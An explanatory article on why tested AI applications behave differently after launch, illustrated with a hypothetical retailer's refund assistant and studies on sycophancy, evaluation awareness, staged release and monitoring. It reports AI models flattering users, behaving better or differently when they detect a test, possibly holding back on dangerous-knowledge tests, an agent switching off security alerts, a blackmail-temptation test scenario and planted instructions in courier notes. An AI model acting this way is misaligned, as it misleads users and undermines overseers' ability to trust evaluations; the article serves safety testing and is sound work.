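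The increase is far too large to be chance, but some of it could come from differences between the two groups of respondents. The World Economic Forum collected the newer responses from 804 qualified participants between August and October 2025, while its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321. The respondents were also mostly not a random sample of companies, since they included executives, academics and public-sector security leaders.

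A "yes" says little about the quality of the process, because an organisation that sends its supplier a questionnaire would give the same answer as one that spends a month attacking the finished application. The question also covers only security, so a company could answer "yes" without checking whether its assistant gives correct answers.

Figures from companies that sell testing are gloomier. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a HackerOne survey of more than 300 security leaders found that 89 per cent of organisations lack comprehensive testing for AI. Yet two-thirds of the respondents said they formally test at least 61 per cent of their AI systems. Both findings can be true if "comprehensive" means a high standard of testing.

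HackerOne also describes a 28-point "AI Security Gap". This appears to be the difference between the 94 per cent of organisations that run more AI systems than a year ago and the two-thirds that test most of theirs. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap isn't the share of AI systems that go untested. ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* reports a survey by another testing company, Applause, in which only a third of organisations had adequate testing practices.

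A more useful survey would ask how many attacks each organisation tried on its most recent application, who carried them out, and whether the results had ever delayed a launch.

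## Why do tested applications behave differently after launch?

An application that passes its tests and is approved can still do worse with customers than with testers. A failure too rare to appear in 1,000 test conversations will appear in a million real ones, attackers change their methods, and a backdoor stays dormant until someone uses its trigger. But applications also fail when customers are honest, their requests are common and the model has no backdoor.

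### Users who leave out what matters

Testers know which facts a decision depends on, so they tend to include them in their messages. For example, a tester playing a customer with a broken kettle mentions when they bought it and how it broke, while a real customer may write only "kettle dead, what now?"

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems. They asked them what care each patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Three groups could chat with an LLM, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers also tested the models alone by giving them the full descriptions directly.

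| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People using an LLM named a relevant condition less often than the control group. They chose the right level of care in under 44.2 per cent of cases, about the same as the control group, although the models alone averaged 56.3 per cent.

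The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

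But more was lost after the model replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, and participants included at most about half of those mentions in their answers. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. If the retailer graded only its assistant's replies, it would miss this kind of failure, because the right answer was in the conversation.

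Neither of the usual substitutes for human testers, exam questions and simulated users, predicted the results. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on matching medical exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the LLMs named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios from the human participants.

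The study tested models from 2024, and its participants only imagined being ill. A newer model that asks better questions might recover much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or just widen the gap between the models' scores and the users'. Refund claims are also simpler than symptoms, so the retailer's drop will probably be smaller. The retailer can measure it by giving 50 people an invented purchase and a reason to return it. After the chat, it asks each person what they think they have to do next and compares the answer with what the assistant told them.

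Real users also keep asking when they don't get what they want. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined. A test that stopped there would have recorded five correct refusals. The reporters then said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, and after two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's politics.

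The problem is older than LLMs. Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they define and record sepsis, so a hospital has to test such a model on its own records.

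### A fault that none of the tests measured

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic update. The new version scored well on prepared test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, so they had no number to support their impression. OpenAI relied on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

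The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they shared a measure with the training. One change in the update rewarded the model for replies like those that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI also looked at thumbs-up ratings in its A/B tests, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in them. OpenAI also suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

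This is a single case, which the company described with hindsight. It doesn't show how often testers have doubts about an update that turns out to be fine, so a rule that any tester can stop a launch might block many good releases. It would be better to turn the doubt into a test. If someone at the retailer feels that the refund assistant gives in too easily, colleagues can write 100 conversations in which the customer is wrong about the policy and insists, then count how often the assistant agrees. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI similarly added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems that it can't yet measure well, even when the A/B results look good.

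### Testing something other than the product

Testers and customers sometimes don't use quite the same application. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 per cent had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

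Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the testers had done part of the work through its API, the interface developers use to connect a model to their own software. Some of Claude's key safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar.

The configuration probably explains little of Claude's error rate. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a chatbot's website can add instructions, searches and filters that a developer would have to supply. But the testers had looked for this difference, and Anthropic said only that the safeguards might have been off. The testers' comparison is hard for outsiders to check, however, because it was internal.

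A similar dispute in 2024 may have had a different answer. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reported that researchers had tested Meta's Llama 2 and got the answer that Californians could vote by text message. Meta pointed out that Llama 2 was a model for developers. When the company put the same questions to Meta AI, its product for the public, most of the replies directed users to the election authorities. Meta was also checking its own product, but it described a specific difference in behaviour.

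Developers sometimes deliberately test a model without some of its safeguards. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without the live product's additional protections, to see how the model behaves when nothing else stops an attack. The finished product is probably harder to break than those scores suggest. Configuration mistakes can also affect test results. Nineteen days after publishing the system card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

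The retailer's test copy also differs from the live assistant, at least in having a dummy bank and invented customers. On launch day, ordinary code can compare the two copies' model version, system prompt, filters and search settings. Staff can then send 100 of the test questions through the public web page. This could reveal problems that testers missed because they sent their messages straight to the application, such as the page cutting messages off after 500 characters.

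### What changes after the test

An assistant that passed in March may be a different application by June, even if the retailer's developers haven't touched it.

A tested application may behave differently after launch because the supplier has updated the model. Williams and colleagues, who use simulated deployments to try to forecast such changes, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For 11 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the preceding model and GPT-5.4, so a company that had measured these rates on the older model would have had seriously outdated figures. Some of these behaviours are so rare that chance may account for part of the change, and the figures come from OpenAI's own chat product rather than its customers' applications.

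A company may not know that its supplier has updated the model. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. If the supplier lets the retailer stay on a fixed model version, the retailer can test a new version before switching. Otherwise, the retailer could send the assistant the same 50 questions every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's, which would cost 10 euros a day at 0.20 euros per conversation.

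New documents can change answers too. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes chatbots that barely mentioned a Missouri political candidate's priorities until the candidate published a page of questions and answers on the campaign website. New documents can also correct an error. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that three AI tools repeated a false allegation about a Senate candidate. When AFP tested them again, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Both of AFP's tests may have been accurate when they were run.

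The refund assistant has a smaller version of this problem. In November, someone adds a page saying that customers can return Christmas presents until 31 January. If the page doesn't make clear that this deadline applies only to presents, the assistant may apply it to all purchases. Tests run in October can't catch this error because the page didn't exist then.

There is less measured evidence about new tools, but they add risk because they can turn a harmless misunderstanding into a harmful one. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) mentions an incident inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. Without access to the alerts, it could have made the same mistake without doing any damage.

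Suppose the retailer gives the refund assistant a tool for sending email. Before this change, an instruction planted in a courier note could at worst make the assistant show private data to the customer in the chat. Now it could make the assistant email that data to anyone. The earlier test results still show how often the model obeys instructions planted in courier notes, but the retailer accepted that rate when obeying them could do less harm.

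### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues that measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. Nine models classified 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers did slightly better, with 0.996 on the agent transcripts. The models labelled too many transcripts as tests, and the question itself sometimes prompted them to treat a transcript as a possible test.

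Researchers also count how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 13 per cent of the time in Anthropic's 2025 tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The safety organisation Apollo Research measured 41.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. The tests were different, so the two figures don't show how fast awareness is growing. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

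Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses cases where it recognises a test but doesn't say so. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and that its measures are imperfect. Researchers with white-box access can check more directly by examining a model's internals. Anthropic found internal features in Sonnet 4.5 that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" and became active in scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

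### What awareness does to results

A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal features linked to test awareness. The model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good scores. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a related experiment that removed a model's reasoning about being in a test, after which its covert misbehaviour increased.

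By contrast, OpenAI found that agents were worse at respecting warnings they came across during a task in a safety test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in the test with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae.

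The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. Their success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for a planted instruction and ignored it.

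Those figures alone could mislead, because a model might guess wrongly in cases that are harder anyway. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the model. Telling it only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that the purpose a model assumes affects its behaviour. The size of the gap between test and use is less certain, because they could only roughly match the test cases to real ones.

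The results from Anthropic and OpenAI don't necessarily conflict, because awareness of a test can bias the result in either direction. A model may recognise a test of its ethics and behave more ethically, or misunderstand a test and fail it as a result. A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a few points from every score. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help testers choose between models.

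An odd test result doesn't necessarily mean that the model knew it was being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra improved little on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and thezvi suspects that it noticed the tests and held back. That could be true, but one outside evaluator found large improvements in the same area, and the model may not have improved at the other tasks.

### Making a test look real

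Scale AI's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* describes an attempt to hide a test from Claude Opus 4. The model played an office assistant that learned from emails that a newer system would replace it and that a colleague was having an affair. In the first version, the company was called "TechCorp" and the model recognised the test at once, as it still did after the testers changed all the names. They then added unrelated emails, such as IT support tickets, and made the incriminating ones subtler. After a few more rounds, the model's reasoning no longer mentioned a test.

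The model may still have detected that it was being tested. OpenAI also finds that newer models are better at spotting invented data and inconsistent tool replies, so a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

None of these experiments shows that awareness changes how an ordinary business application handles routine requests. Most of them involved temptations, warnings or dangerous knowledge, and the comparison with real use covered coding agents. A message about a broken kettle looks much the same whether a tester or a customer writes it, so the assistant has no obvious reason to treat the two differently. However, test data often contains clues, such as a customer called Test User, order number 12345 or 300 purchases on the same day. The refund assistant might also mistake a genuine note in an order record, such as "hold refund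 until parcel arrives", for an injection test and ignore it, much as OpenAI's models seem to have ignored warnings.

The retailer can check this fairly easily by running 200 claims twice, once with obviously invented data and once with realistic names, dates and order histories. Suppose the assistant's decisions differ on 12 claims, and in 11 of them it is wrong only with the realistic data. If realism made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred. The retailer should then rely only on the realistic version. An even split would suggest that the clues don't matter much, at least for this model and these claims.

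### Tests built from real conversations

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to base it on real use. Williams and colleagues did this by having a new model write the next reply in old ChatGPT conversations. In these simulations, the model showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested about as often as in live use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

This method can also find faults that nobody thought to test for. After one model's release, Williams and colleagues showed that an automated search of the simulated conversations would have revealed beforehand that the model was passing off calculations as web searches. A similar search could help the retailer, whose acceptance criteria can cover only the failures that someone has imagined.

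Testers without access to real conversations can use public ones. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write new final replies. Forecasts based on these replies were weaker than those from private data but still informative. Public conversations are rarely about refunds, and they become outdated as people find new uses for chatbots.

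The retailer has its own support conversations, but customers wrote those messages to human staff and may write differently to a machine. Once the assistant has handled a few thousand real claims, those records will be better material for testing the next version. Even then, the method tests only the assistant's replies. It would catch a wrong answer to a vague message, but not a customer's misunderstanding of a correct answer, which Bean and colleagues found to be the larger problem.

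### Releasing in stages

If real use reveals faults that tests miss, a company can start with limited use and monitor it closely. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

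A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400, the physician reviews each decision afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample. In the first stage, a mistake the physician notices never reaches the patient. In the second, the patient may already be using the wrong cream, but the physician can still correct the treatment. In the third, the physician does not review most prescriptions.

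If the physician found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 without a mistake, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent. The weekly sample is much less sensitive. If it contained 20 prescriptions, a fault affecting 1 per cent of patients would have about an 18 per cent chance of appearing each week. Such a sample may be acceptable for acne creams, where a mistake usually does limited harm, but it would be a poor way to supervise prescriptions for heart drugs.

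The pilot began only in October 2026, so it can't yet show whether loosening oversight at these points is safe. The numbers also depend on an attentive physician, and someone who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may read the next ten less carefully. Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first 100 would test this.

The retailer could copy the scheme by having staff approve the assistant's first 100 refunds, review the next 400 the day after payment, and then check a weekly sample. At 5 euros each, the first 500 reviews would cost 2,500 euros. Full approval should resume automatically whenever the supplier changes the model or the retailer adds a tool, since the first 500 refunds are weaker evidence of how the new version will behave.

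OpenAI also releases its models in stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model moves from isolated research systems to use by employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. These reviews do sometimes stop a release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But a small first stage helps only if it measures the right thing. The A/B test of GPT-4o was also a small first stage, but users liked the model's flattery, so their approval didn't reveal it as a problem.

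### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring worked better than testing in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday knew that the model was not behaving as intended. The rollout reached far more users than the A/B test and produced more varied feedback than ratings, which made the fault obvious.

A refund assistant has fewer users, so how fast the retailer notices a fault depends heavily on what it monitors. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day and an update raises its failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent. If staff read 50 random conversations a day, they need 18 days, or about 900 conversations, for an 80 per cent chance of recognising the increase. If ordinary code can detect the failure in every conversation, for example by finding refunds larger than the purchase, the daily count rises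 from about 20 to about 40, which is noticeable on the first day.

Code can't detect every failure, so the retailer needs both automated counts and staff who read chats. Code can count refunds per customer, handovers to staff, complaints and abandoned chats, while staff look for problems that these counts would miss. Abandoned chats are worth reading first, because customers who gave up are the least likely to complain.

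Once the retailer knows about a fault, it needs a quick way to undo the change. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm, and began fully restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Some users had the faulty model for up to five days. If a bad update made the refund assistant pay an extra 25 invalid claims a day at 35 euros each, five days would cost the retailer about 4,400 euros.

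Rollback works only if the old version still exists. The retailer has to save the system prompt, documents, filters and tool settings together, since an old prompt may refer to a tool that has since changed. It can't save a model that the supplier hosts, and the supplier may retire it. So the retailer also needs a switch that turns off automatic refunds and sends every claim to staff. Before launch, the testers should use that switch on a busy afternoon, time how long it takes to work, and check what happens to refunds already in progress.
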